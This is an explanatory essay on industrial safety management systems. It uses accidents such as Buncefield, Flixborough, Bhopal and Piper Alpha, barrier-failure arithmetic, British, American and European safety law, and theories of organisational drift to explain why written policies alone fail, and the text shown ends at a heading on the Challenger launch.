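# Safety management systems and why written policies alone do not prevent major accidents

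## What a safety management system is

A safety management system is the set of documented arrangements by which an organisation finds its hazards, controls them, checks that the controls work and corrects the faults it finds. Chemical plants, oil platforms, railways and airlines run such systems, usually because the law requires it. The documents range from the directors' policy statement to the form a technician fills in after testing an alarm. Companies with thorough documents have still had explosions, crashes and toxic releases, and investigators have often found that the company's own manual already required the precautions that would have helped.

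On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol from a pipeline. The level gauge stuck, so the control room reading stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in. A separate switch, which should have closed the pipeline valves at a very high level, did not work. More than 250,000 litres ran out of the roof vents, and the vapour exploded just after six on Sunday morning. The blast injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the industrial estate next door was nearly empty at that hour. The operator had a safety report and a head-office manual, and independent auditors had reviewed its system. The COMAH Competent Authority, which enforces Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations, concluded in *Buncefield* (2011) that the accident might well not have happened if the site had done what the manual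 required.

### The basic terms

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), which governs sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances, defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance or situation that could cause damage. Petrol, for example, is a hazard wherever anyone stores it. The directive defines risk as the likelihood of a specific effect within a given period or in given circumstances. Transport specialists tend to include severity as well. *Safety Management Systems* (2018), the record of an expert roundtable at the International Transport Forum, treats risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. This definition lets people compare a frequent small harm with a rare enormous one.

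A barrier is anything that stops a hazard from becoming an accident, or limits the harm if it does. Relief valves, alarms, trained operators and the retaining wall, or bund, around a tank are all barriers. A major accident is a rare event with very large consequences. In the directive, the term means an event such as a large release, fire or explosion that gets out of control and seriously endangers people or the environment. In transport, it would be a crash or a sinking.

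Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases from industrial plant. Personal safety means preventing common injuries to individual workers, such as falls and cuts. They need different work, because helmets and handrails don't fix a stuck gauge, and a site can reduce its injuries to almost none while its tanks become more dangerous. The COMAH Competent Authority found that Buncefield's system concentrated too much on personal safety. For instance, the site evaluated its contractors on their personal protection while on site but not on their technical ability, even though one of them maintained the gauge and had installed the switch.

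The term "safety management system" is less precise than its use in law might suggest. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) defines it as "a planned, documented and verifiable method of managing hazards and associated risks". According to the review, the systems developed haphazardly, as regulators gathered activities that looked like good practice because companies wanted to know what they had to do to comply. The 50 experts at the ITF roundtable could not agree on an exact definition, but they agreed that the system is a tool for managers making decisions.

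### The cycle, for one petrol tank

Lists of what a system must contain vary in length. An annex to the European Union directive has seven headings, while *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* (Accou and Reniers, 2020) reproduces a list of ten elements common to most industries. The lists describe much the same loop, which HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarises in the title of its introductory guide, *Plan, Do, Check, Act*. Filling a tank with petrol illustrates each step, and the Buncefield accident shows how each can fail.

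The loop starts with a policy, in which the directive requires an operator to write down its aims and the responsibilities of management. The operator must also see that the policy is properly implemented. For the tank, the policy is useful because it assigns duties, making one named person responsible for the gauge and another for the shut-off switch. Buncefield's operator was a joint venture whose board had no employees and met twice a year. A contractor wrote the operator's safety report, and the board never scrutinised it.

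Next, staff identify the hazards. They work through the ways a filling operation could go wrong (someone opens the valve to the wrong tank, the tank has less room than the plan assumed, the gauge sticks) and estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be. Nobody at Buncefield had assessed the risks of control-room operations. The fire assessments covered only one burning tank at a time, but the fire engulfed more than twenty.

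The company uses that analysis to choose its controls. Some are equipment, such as the gauge, the alarms and the switch. Others are rules about which tank to use, how high to fill it and what to do when an alarm sounds. The controls also include maintenance to keep the equipment working and training to keep staff competent. Buncefield's written procedures contained no guidance on whether a supervisor could ever fill a tank past the high-level alarm, and the eight supervisors each used the alarms differently.

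The controls also include management of change, a required review of the risks of altering equipment, procedures or staffing before the alteration is made. In July 2004 the site fitted a new high-level switch to the tank. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch. The site's safety report required a management-of-change review for replacing critical equipment, but no one considered holding one.

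Monitoring means watching the controls between accidents by logging faults, testing equipment and reporting near misses. Auditors then check whether the system exists, whether people follow it and whether it works. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, auditors at Buncefield concentrated on whether a system was in place and did not check whether anyone used it or whether it was effective.

The last step in the cycle is correction, which gets the findings to people with the authority and money to act on them. Buncefield's auditors raised one relevant point in their 2004 report, advising that the staff who supervised contractors should be competent enough for the risk of the contract. The site appears to have done little or nothing about it.

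All of these failures could happen without anyone changing a document. Accou and Reniers report a related complaint from across the safety literature, that requiring written procedures can turn the whole system into paperwork detached from the work it describes. They would still keep the concept of a safety management system, but tie it more closely to operations.

### What barriers are worth

To calculate how often an accident is likely to happen despite a set of barriers, engineers estimate how often an upset occurs that would lead to the accident if nothing stopped it. They then multiply that frequency by the chance that each barrier fails when it is needed. *All Measures Necessary* (2016), the COMAH Competent Authority's guidance for British inspectors, sets out the method.

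The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that once a year a delivery runs on past the point where it should have stopped. Three barriers stand between that upset and a spill: an alarm with an operator who responds to it, an automatic switch that closes the valve, and a controller at the far end of the pipeline who stops the pump when the metered volume exceeds the order. Each fails 1 time in 10, independently of the others. The expected frequency of accidents is then

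1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year,

or one accident in 1,000 years. Now let maintenance slide. Nobody tests the alarm, the switch stays disabled after its last check, and the distant controller is covering two jobs. If each barrier now fails 1 time in 2, the frequency becomes

1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 a year,

or one accident in 8 years. Each barrier is five times worse and the plant is 125 times worse, because the deteriorations multiply just as the protections did. The manual still lists three barriers.

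The weak point is the source of the 1-in-10 figure. After Buncefield, operators of fuel depots sent calculations of this type to the regulator, and Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined fifteen of them in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The usual value for the failure of a gauge, or of an operator responding to an alarm, was 0.1, which the analysts had generally copied from an engineering standard without evidence from the site. One of the fifteen nearly matches the example above, with upsets adding up to 0.93 a year and three barriers at 0.1 each, which gives an overfill about once in 1,075 years. Another had almost the same rate of upsets, 0.95 a year, but put the failure chances of its three barriers at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.42, which gives an overfill about once in 21 years. This fifty-fold difference comes almost entirely from the estimates of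 how well the barriers work. The calculations alone don't show how much of it reflects the equipment and how much reflects the analyst's optimism.

### Shared causes

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose each barrier in the sound plant still fails 1 time in 10, but one in ten of those failures comes from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut. All three barriers then fail together on slightly more than 1 upset in 100, and the expected interval drops from 1,000 years to about 93. If every failure has the same cause, three barriers protect no better than one, and the interval is 10 years.

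In its guidance for British inspectors, the COMAH Competent Authority treats it as a common mistake to count barriers as independent when they can fail from the same cause. It advises counting two alarms that take their reading from a single level sensor as one barrier, since both fail if the sensor does. People can be a shared cause as well, because there is little reason to expect an operator who has not responded to an alarm to then close a valve by hand. Chambers and colleagues found that many of the fifteen calculations failed to show that their barriers were independent. In the study with the pessimistic figures, they thought the barriers shared too many components to be effective at all.

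Buncefield's tank had three level alarms, set one above another, and all three took their reading from the gauge that stuck. Supervisors also routinely relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, so the alarms had become part of ordinary operation and were no longer a backup for someone watching the level. The switch was a separate device, so it was independent on an engineering drawing. But the same contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch and maintained the gauge. It misunderstood the switch and never found the cause of the gauge's faults. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the unreliable gauge made the site more dependent on the switch, but the switch was frequently inoperable, which made the site rely on the gauge again. The Authority also says management did not examine the two together. Dependence of this kind is hard to include in a calculation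 because it arises from contracts and workloads rather than wiring.

### Why a clean record proves little

A company that has gone ten years without a major accident will naturally cite this as evidence that its system works. The strength of that evidence can be calculated. If accidents occur at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of none in T years is e^(−T/M), where M is the average number of years between accidents. The table applies the formula to the illustrative plants.

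| Plant, with one upset a year | Expected interval between accidents | Chance of a clean decade |
|---|---|---|
| Three sound, independent barriers | 1,000 years | 99% |
| Sound barriers, one failure in ten shared | about 93 years | 90% |
| Sound barriers, every failure shared | 10 years | 37% |
| Three neglected, independent barriers | 8 years | 29% |

The neglected plant is 125 times as dangerous as the sound one, yet it still has about a 29 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident. If an inspector initially thinks a plant is equally likely to be neglected or sound, ten years without an accident should make the inspector only about 78 per cent confident that it is sound. A single plant's accident record cannot practically distinguish finer grades of safety. The plant would have to run for about 3,000 years without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that accidents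 happen no more often than once in 1,000 years.

Major accidents are too rare for a single site's accident record to show much about its safety. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counts 11,059 sites under the directive in 2022 and 62 major accidents from 2019 to 2022, or roughly one accident for every 700 years of operation at a single site. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since some accident reports are published years late. At the reported rate, a site ten times as dangerous as the average would still have about an 87 per cent chance of going ten years without a major accident. Figures pooled over thousands of sites are useful for assessing the industry, but they are almost no help in assessing a particular site.

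The formula's assumption of a steady rate is also generous. Buncefield's operator was handling four times as much fuel in 2005 as in the late 1960s. Much of the increase came after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002, so the depot's record before then came from an easier operation.

An inspector can learn far more from a few afternoons of testing the barriers than from a decade without accidents. A barrier that fails 1 time in 10 has only about a 1 in 600 chance of failing five or more of ten tests, whereas one that fails half the time has a 62 per cent chance. Testing is also the only way to find out whether equipment like the high-level switch works, because on an ordinary day it does nothing either way. Safety engineers call measures of the state of the controls "leading indicators" and counts of past failures "lagging indicators".

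Buncefield had plenty of evidence of the first kind. The gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August 2005 and the explosion. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top of its travel and letting it settle again. Another busy petrol tank had earlier run for at least nine months without a high-level switch. The 14 failures were not in the site's electronic defect log, and the Operations Manager did not know how often the gauge had stuck.

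## How written safety systems became law, 1972 to 1996

Until the 1970s, British safety law mostly listed physical requirements, such as machine guards, lighting and ventilation. Few rules covered how a company organised its own safety. In May 1970 the government appointed a committee to review the subject under Lord Robens, who ran the nationalised coal industry. The committee reported in July 1972, and its argument about the limits of inspection is still used. For example, in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, Payne (2018) sent the full text to an Australian parliamentary inquiry into unpaid wages.

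### The Robens argument

About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain and half a million were being injured. The death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the 1900s to 4.5. But the committee found no clear trend during the 1960s, and it suspected that the traditional method had stopped producing gains. Under that method, Britain had accumulated nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of supporting regulations, which even the inspectors found hard to follow.

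Inspectors could not know every plant. In Hansard's *Safety and health at work*, the record of a parliamentary debate on the report, a speaker quotes the Chief Inspector of Factories, who had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or about 310 each. An inspector visiting one every working day would need well over a year to see all 310 once, and would know each only as it was on the day of the visit.

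Rules also became outdated and were slow to replace. Regulations from 1921 still covered a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more, and the regulations for chemical works dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical industry. According to Ashton (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, the committee found that new factory regulations had recently taken five years on average to go from first draft to law, and one set had taken fifteen.

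Even up-to-date rules often did not address the cause of an accident. In a 1966 survey, factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of regulations. They thought more regulations would not have helped, because most accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

The people on site every day were best placed to deal with such causes. A company chooses its equipment, alters it and watches it run, so it should learn of a new hazard long before an inspector or a legislator does. The Robens committee therefore put the primary responsibility on those who create the risks and those who work with them, and called for "a more effectively self-regulating system". It thought that a large body of rules undermined self-regulation by leading people to treat safety as the inspector's job.

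The committee proposed keeping regulation but putting it under a single Act with general duties and a single national authority, with more use of codes of practice in place of detailed rules. It would have kept criminal prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. It also suggested requiring firms with ten or more workers to write down their safety policy and the arrangements for carrying it out. Ashton notes that Parliament lowered the figure to five.

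Critics thought the plan trusted employers too much. The Trades Union Congress opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, and wanted more inspectors and higher fines. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, summed up the plan's philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." Robens was an awkward advocate because a tribunal had strongly criticised him and his Coal Board over the 1966 disaster at Aberfan, where a tip of mining waste slid onto a Welsh village and its school. Ashton also reports a historian's finding that joint safety committees had spread after a minister threatened to make them compulsory. Robens's committee had taken them as a sign of healthy voluntary effort.

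The argument has another weakness when applied to major accidents. The committee's figures on rule-breaking came from personal safety incidents it called "common accidents", such as falls and dropped objects, so they don't show whether detailed rules help prevent explosions. The point about knowledge does apply to chemical plants, perhaps more strongly, because each plant is different. But a company that knows about a hazard may still lack a reason to spend money on reducing it, and the committee's examples of good practice came mainly from large companies that were already spending the money.

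Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in July 1974. The Act requires employers to protect their workers, and other people affected by the work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". British courts take this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

### Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

The committee had warned that industry was storing flammable and explosive materials on a scale nobody had imagined ten years earlier. On 1 June 1974, while the Act was still before Parliament, a chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire exploded and killed 28 people. It was a Saturday, and far more people would have died on a weekday.

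The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, through six reactors in a row. In March staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe 20 inches across, although the openings at each end were 28 inches. The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe had a bend, and flexible bellows connected it to the reactors. Its designers sketched it in chalk on the workshop floor. They did not calculate how the internal pressure would push on the bend and the bellows, or test the pipe to the pressure at which the relief valves would open. The post of works engineer was vacant. After two months in service the pipe gave way and released tens of tonnes of vapour.

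Flixborough is the standard example used to argue for management of change. The original plant had gone through a proper design process, but a repair intended to restart production bypassed it. The public inquiry concluded that modifications should meet the same standards of design and testing as the original plant. The accident also showed a weakness in Robens's reasoning, which assumed that the people closest to a hazard could recognise it. The operator was closer to the hazard than any inspector, but nobody on the site at the time had the engineering knowledge to recognise it.

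At Seveso, north of Milan, the company knew more about the hazard than its neighbours did. On 10 July 1976 a reactor at the ICMESA works overheated after staff had shut it down for the weekend. A safety disc burst, as designed, and vented the contents into the open air. The cloud contained dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Nobody died immediately, but many residents, mostly children, developed a disfiguring skin disease. The authorities did not begin to evacuate the worst-affected area until about two weeks after the release, partly because they had not known what was in the cloud. In 1982 the European Community adopted the first Seveso directive, which required operators of the most dangerous sites to tell the authorities which dangerous substances they held and to help prepare emergency plans. It also required that people living nearby receive safety information.

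The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, had several barriers against the accident of 2 December 1984. That night water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid, and set off a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of gas over the city. Union Carbide blamed a saboteur for the water, while others blamed the washing of nearby pipes. The gas killed at least 2,000 people within days, and estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000.

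A refrigeration unit should have kept the liquid cold enough to slow such a reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber for neutralising escaping gas was on standby. The flare tower, which should have burned off the remaining gas, was out of use because a corroded section of pipe needed replacing. Even in working order, the scrubber and flare were probably too small for a release of that size. Bhopal therefore pushed lawmakers, especially in the United States, towards rules on maintenance, testing and the consequences for people living nearby if the safeguards failed.

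### Piper Alpha: the permit and the pump

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil platform more than 100 miles north-east of Aberdeen, operated by the American company Occidental. It was designed for oil, but according to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, Occidental later added gas-processing equipment next to the control room and underneath the accommodation. The original safety design dealt with fire, and the company did not effectively reconsider it when gas brought the danger of explosion.

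Maintenance on the platform ran on permits to work, forms that each authorise a particular job on particular equipment. Before the job starts, operating staff make the equipment safe, for example by cutting its power and closing its valves, and sign the form. One central point issues all the permits, which should stop two jobs from conflicting (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). When the work ends, maintenance staff formally hand the equipment back to the operating staff. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* advises inspectors to check that this handover happens and that whoever runs the plant knows what the maintenance involves and how long it should take. Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operating staff to meet at the end of a shift, inspect the site and sign the permits together.

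On 6 July 1988, two permits applied to pump A, one of the platform's two pumps for condensate, the liquid (here mostly propane) that forms when natural gas cools. One permit took the pump out of service for an overhaul, which nobody had begun. The other covered its pressure relief valve, which a fitter had removed for recertification, leaving a metal plate, or blind flange, over the open pipe. When the valve was ready, there was no lifting equipment to put it back, and the crew suspended the permit until morning rather than work overtime. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the maintenance supervisor found the control-room staff deep in conversation, so he wrote "SUSP" on the permit and left it on the desk.

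At the shift handover the outgoing staff mentioned the pump overhaul but not the valve. Neither permit referred to the other, and the control-room and maintenance logs had no entry about the valve. Staff filed suspended permits in the safety office by trade, not location, so even an operator who went there to ask about pump A could have missed the valve permit. The gap where the valve belonged was one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away, so it was not easy to see from the pump either.

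At about 21.45 the working pump, B, stopped and would not restart. The operators knew that pump A was awaiting an overhaul but that nobody had taken it apart, and Macleod and Richardson think it was reasonable for them to consider using it. They apparently restored its power and opened its valves, which had no locks. Condensate then leaked past the plate, which nobody had fully tightened or pressure-tested. As little as 30 kilograms, escaping over half a minute, could have caused the explosion at about 22.00. This is the inquiry's most probable account, but it cannot be certain because most of the wreckage was on the seabed and none of the platform's senior managers survived.

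The explosion ruptured an oil line, and the fire spread to the gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. Those pipelines burst at about 22.20, 22.50 and 23.20. Two neighbouring platforms went on producing oil, Tartan for 40 minutes and Claymore for an hour, and some of it flowed back and fed the fire. Smoke covered the helicopter deck within about a minute. At least 81 men died in the accommodation block, where they had gone, as trained, to wait for evacuation. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. Two rescuers also died.

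### What the Cullen inquiry found

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. He found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that staff did not comply with it and lacked the training for it, and that nobody monitored it. The lapses on 6 July were habitual. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of his report, lists missing signatures and gas-test results, operators who signed off jobs without visiting the site, and supervisors who regularly left permits on the desk.

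Occidental had checks on all this. The platform's lead safety operator monitored the permits and reported no problems. Managers took the lack of bad news to mean that the system worked. McKeever and Lawrenson, in *Safety Management Offshore*, quote the inquiry's finding that a corporate audit in late 1987 examined hundreds of Piper Alpha's permits and reported no deficiencies. Reading forms at head office could not have shown whether anyone had visited the job. But signatures were often missing from the forms too, so the audit seems to have been a poor check even of the paperwork.

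An accident on the platform had also killed a rigger in September 1987. In a 2018 speech Cullen described how the night shift had improvised a lifting job without a further permit, after getting too little information from the day shift. Occidental's investigators did not examine the quality of the handover between the maintenance leaders, and the measures that followed had no lasting effect. The company pleaded guilty over the death but did not substantively improve the permit system.

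The failure of the fire pumps, by contrast, came from following a safety precaution. The crew switched the pumps from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, because an intake might suck someone in. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time. An audit in 1983 had recommended ending the practice, and other platforms switched to manual only when a diver was working close to an intake. On the night of the explosion, nobody could get through the smoke and flames to start the pumps. Water might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to delay their rupture, though a test two months earlier had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the module where the fires were worst.

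Consultants warned Occidental in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight. In 1988, a report by its facilities engineering manager warned that a large fire could destroy the platform's structural strength within 10 to 15 minutes. According to Cullen, management did not believe such a fire would happen and relied on "merely a qualitative opinion" instead of a systematic assessment. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Robens, because the operator knew the hazard best, from its own reports, and still did not act on that knowledge.

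John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented the inquiry's report to Parliament on 12 November 1990, as Hansard (1990) records. Cullen made 106 recommendations. He kept Robens's principle that those who create a risk are responsible for it, and he preferred rules that set a goal to rules that specify equipment. But his main proposal, described in Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), added a requirement for each operator to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its installation was acceptably safe. The case would have to show that the company had a working safety management system, and use numerical risk estimates to show that the crew would have a temporary refuge able to withstand an accident while they organised their escape. Cullen also wanted to transfer offshore safety to HSE from the Department of Energy, which had a conflict of interest because it was also responsible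 for developing oil and gas production.

Cullen's inquiry examined the failure of a written safety system and recommended making such systems compulsory. To address the risk that these would fail too, he said auditors must examine what people do as well as what the procedure says. He also thought companies should write their own systems, because people are more likely to follow arrangements they have devised themselves.

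### What the offshore law requires

HSE set up its Offshore Safety Division in April 1991, and Barrell (1992) described safety management systems and safety cases as its top priority. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in November 1992 and, according to HSE, took effect on 31 May 1993. An operator had to show that its management system was adequate, that it had arrangements for audit, and that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to the lowest level reasonably practicable.

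The 1992 regulations mainly required operators to produce a safety case and get the regulator to accept it. They governed physical work by also requiring operators to follow the procedures described in the safety case, so an operator who ignored its own safety case broke the law. New regulations in 2005 and 2015 replaced those of 1992 but kept the requirement for an accepted safety case. Later critics questioned whether operators used such documents to test safety or merely to assert it.

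Undersea shut-off valves are an example of goal-setting in practice. Piper Alpha had none on its gas pipelines, and management had rejected them as impractical. Such a valve could have stopped the pipeline gas from feeding the fire. According to Hansard's *Offshore installations*, Cullen recommended no immediate requirement to fit them. Operators would instead show in their safety cases that they had made adequate provision against the hazard. They could then choose a better solution where a valve made little sense, but they could also avoid fitting one by making a persuasive argument. Thirty years after the disaster, Loss Prevention Bulletin reported that the valves were common but not universal worldwide, and that some operators had installed them without putting them into service.

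### What the American and European laws require

The US Congress responded to Bhopal and to later explosions at American plants with the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required two agencies to write rules. One of them, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its process safety management standard in 1992. The standard has 14 elements. The table follows the text in force in August 2026, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. That text still includes the 1994 to 1997 deadlines for the first hazard analyses.

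| Element | Required on paper | Required at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Employee participation | A written plan | Managers consult staff and give them access to the analyses |
| Process safety information | Data on chemicals, process limits and equipment; a record that equipment meets good engineering practice | The equipment has to match the record |
| Process hazard analysis | A team study, revised at least every five years | The company controls the hazards and acts on the findings |
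| Operating procedures | Written instructions, certified each year | Staff follow them and use safe work practices |
| Training | A record of who learned what, and how the employer checked | Operators understand the process, with a refresher every three years |
| Contractors | An injury log; training records | Contractors know the hazards and follow the site's rules |
| Pre-startup review | No set form | New or altered equipment matches its design before chemicals go in |
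| Mechanical integrity | Maintenance procedures; a record of every test | Staff test the equipment and correct unsafe faults |
| Hot work | A permit for welding and similar jobs | Fire precautions are in place before work starts |
| Management of change | A procedure covering the reason, effects, duration and approval of a change | Affected staff receive training before start-up |
| Incident investigation | A report, kept for five years | Investigators start within 48 hours, and the company resolves their findings |
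| Emergency planning | An emergency action plan | Staff can carry it out |
| Compliance audit | A certified audit every three years | The company corrects what the auditors find |
| Trade secrets | No set form | People who need safety information get it, whatever its commercial value |

Very few of these duties concern the state of the equipment itself. The clearest is the mechanical integrity duty, which requires an employer to correct a fault that puts equipment outside its acceptable limits before using it again, or promptly if other measures keep the operation safe in the meantime. Bhopal's idle safeguards would plainly have breached such a rule. The duty on engineering standards, by contrast, is to "document that equipment complies". The standard sets no maximum level of risk, so an inspector cannot compare a plant's hazard analysis with a legal limit.

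The standard also leaves much of the permit-to-work system to the employer. It specifies a permit only for hot work. Opening a pipe, the job that led to the loss of Piper Alpha, comes under "safe work practices", which the employer must develop and implement, but the standard does not prescribe their form. It also exempts oil and gas drilling, as well as flammable liquids in unpressurised tanks if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration. A petrol tank like the one at Buncefield would therefore generally be exempt.

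The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996 to protect the public outside the plant. For the more hazardous processes, the rule repeats most of OSHA's prevention elements. Its main addition is a plan that the company must file with the agency, including a five-year accident history and an estimate of how far the worst release would reach. The estimate may count passive barriers, such as a retaining wall. It must assume that safeguards that have to switch on, such as a scrubber, fail as they did at Bhopal. A separate clause of the Clean Air Act requires companies to design and maintain a safe facility. The EPA has since revised its rule several times, both tightening and loosening it.

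The European Union replaced its 1982 directive with Seveso II in December 1996. One reason legislators gave was that management and organisational failings lay behind most of the major accidents reported in the Community. Seveso II required every operator it covered to write a major-accident prevention policy and put it into practice. Operators of sites with larger quantities of dangerous substances also had to submit a safety report showing that they had a safety management system to carry out the policy.

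Besides requiring documents, Seveso II required operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Authorities had to shut down all or part of a site if its precautions were seriously deficient. The 2012 directive that replaced Seveso II keeps this structure. Seveso II also required inspectors to examine the systems actually in use at a site, whether or not the operator had submitted its report. Buncefield was operating under the British regulations that implemented Seveso II.

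## Why organisations depart from their own rules

Occidental's permit procedure required staff to inspect each job and sign the forms together. On Piper Alpha they often did neither, though no manager seems to have decided that they should stop. Between 1976 and 1999, researchers published several explanations of how an organisation can stray far from its own rules while most of its people believe they are doing their jobs properly.

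### Turner: disasters that incubate

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied the reports of public inquiries to learn what the organisations had in common before anything went wrong. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared three of these reports, including the one on Aberfan. He developed the argument in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*.

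In Turner's account, an organisation starts with shared beliefs about its hazards and with precautions that suit those beliefs. Events that don't fit these beliefs then accumulate, and people miss or misread them. Turner called this the incubation period, and in his three cases it lasted for years. Eventually a triggering event exposes the gap between belief and reality. After the disaster and the rescue, an inquiry helps the organisation adopt new beliefs and rules.

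*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, gives his reasons why people fail to notice danger in time. They hold their beliefs too rigidly, or a visible problem acts as a decoy, drawing attention away from a larger one. Buncefield's concentration on personal safety would count as a decoy. Managers also dismiss complaints from outsiders, as the Coal Board did at Aberfan. Information is scattered among people who don't compare it. Some precautions are so out of date that staff ignore them, and people are reluctant to expect the worst.

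Turner thought some of this blindness was unavoidable in any organisation. People can coordinate only if they ignore most things, and he suggested that they do so by agreeing to "neglect the same kinds of consideration". A hazard study can have this effect. Buncefield's fire assessments dealt with a fire in a single tank, which gave staff no reason to consider a fire involving twenty.

The main difficulty with the theory is hindsight. Investigators start from the explosion and work backwards, so the warning that mattered stands out from all those that led nowhere. Turner knew this and cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, later pointed out that investigators examine the systems that failed but not similar ones that didn't, so nobody knows how many organisations have ignored similar warnings for decades without an accident. The objection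 applies to any theory built mainly on inquiry reports.

### Reason: conditions that lie dormant

The psychologist James Reason shifted attention from operators to the people who had set up their jobs. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, which are front-line errors with an immediate effect, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions whose harm stays hidden until something else goes wrong. He compared latent failures to germs that live in a body without making it ill. In what became known as the Swiss cheese model, an accident happens only when several weaknesses in management, working conditions and barriers line up and nothing stops the sequence. On Piper Alpha, the active failure was starting pump A, and one latent failure was filing permits by trade instead of location.

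Reason's figures came from the American nuclear industry, which had analysed 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52 per cent of these causes. Deficient procedures or documents accounted for 43 per cent of the human performance problems (about 22 per cent of all root causes), and failure to follow procedures accounted for 16 per cent (about 8 per cent of all root causes). Deficient procedures or documents were therefore a root cause more than twice as often as failure to follow procedures. The figures depend on how the industry's analysts sorted the causes, but they suggest that disobedience was not the whole problem.

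Senior managers create latent failures partly because they get better information about production than about safety. Spending on production has a fairly certain return and quick results, whereas spending on safety is meant to prevent accidents, and the feedback is intermittent and often misleading. When bad news arrives, managers may blame careless operators. Reason observed that they often support this explanation by listing the safety devices and procedures already in place, so a thorough manual can make a warning easier to dismiss.

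Reason (2000) stressed in *Human error* that the decisions behind latent "conditions" need not be mistaken. Switching Piper Alpha's fire pumps to manual, for example, was a reasonable way to protect a diver near the intake, but it became dangerous when it was done routinely.

Reason admitted that his comparison of hidden faults to germs was vague, and that it would be of little use if people could identify the faults only after an accident. Every organisation makes imperfect decisions, so investigators can always find some to blame afterwards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies disaster research to AI, adds that the Swiss cheese model treats failures as random, when they often follow from the structure of the system. At Buncefield, for example, the gauge and the switch had the same contractor.

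### Rasmussen: drift under pressure

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, argued that several barriers can weaken together because the same pressures act on everyone who looks after them. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload is more than staff will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to stay away from bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to keep their workload acceptable. People are always trying small variations in how they work, and both pressures favour the ones that lead towards the safety boundary.

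People rarely follow written rules exactly. Whoever writes a procedure usually has one task in mind, but the worker has several under way at once. Civil servants can stage a strike simply by obeying every rule. Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, and Rasmussen thought their violations were often rational given the workload. After almost any accident, an investigator can therefore find someone who broke a rule, whether or not the breach explains much about the accident.

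Having several barriers makes the drift harder to see. In the petrol-tank example, three barriers that each failed 1 time in 10 gave one accident in 1,000 years. If one department lets its barrier decline until it fails 1 time in 2, the interval drops to 200 years, and nothing visible changes. All three departments can make the same saving, each relying on the other two, and the interval then drops to 8 years. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, layered defences are likely to degenerate over time.

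Rasmussen's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. According to Rasmussen, the ship's design, extra equipment, overloaded lorries, excess passengers, an unsuitable berth and pressure on the timetable all contributed. The people responsible for these worked in different departments and companies, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

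He was sceptical of the obvious remedies. If engineers widen the margin, people adapt and use it up. A safety campaign counters the drift only while the campaign lasts. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. That is feasible for a tank with a reliable gauge, but much less so where nobody knows how close the danger is. The model also doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift, which makes it hard to test.

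### Vaughan: the Challenger launch

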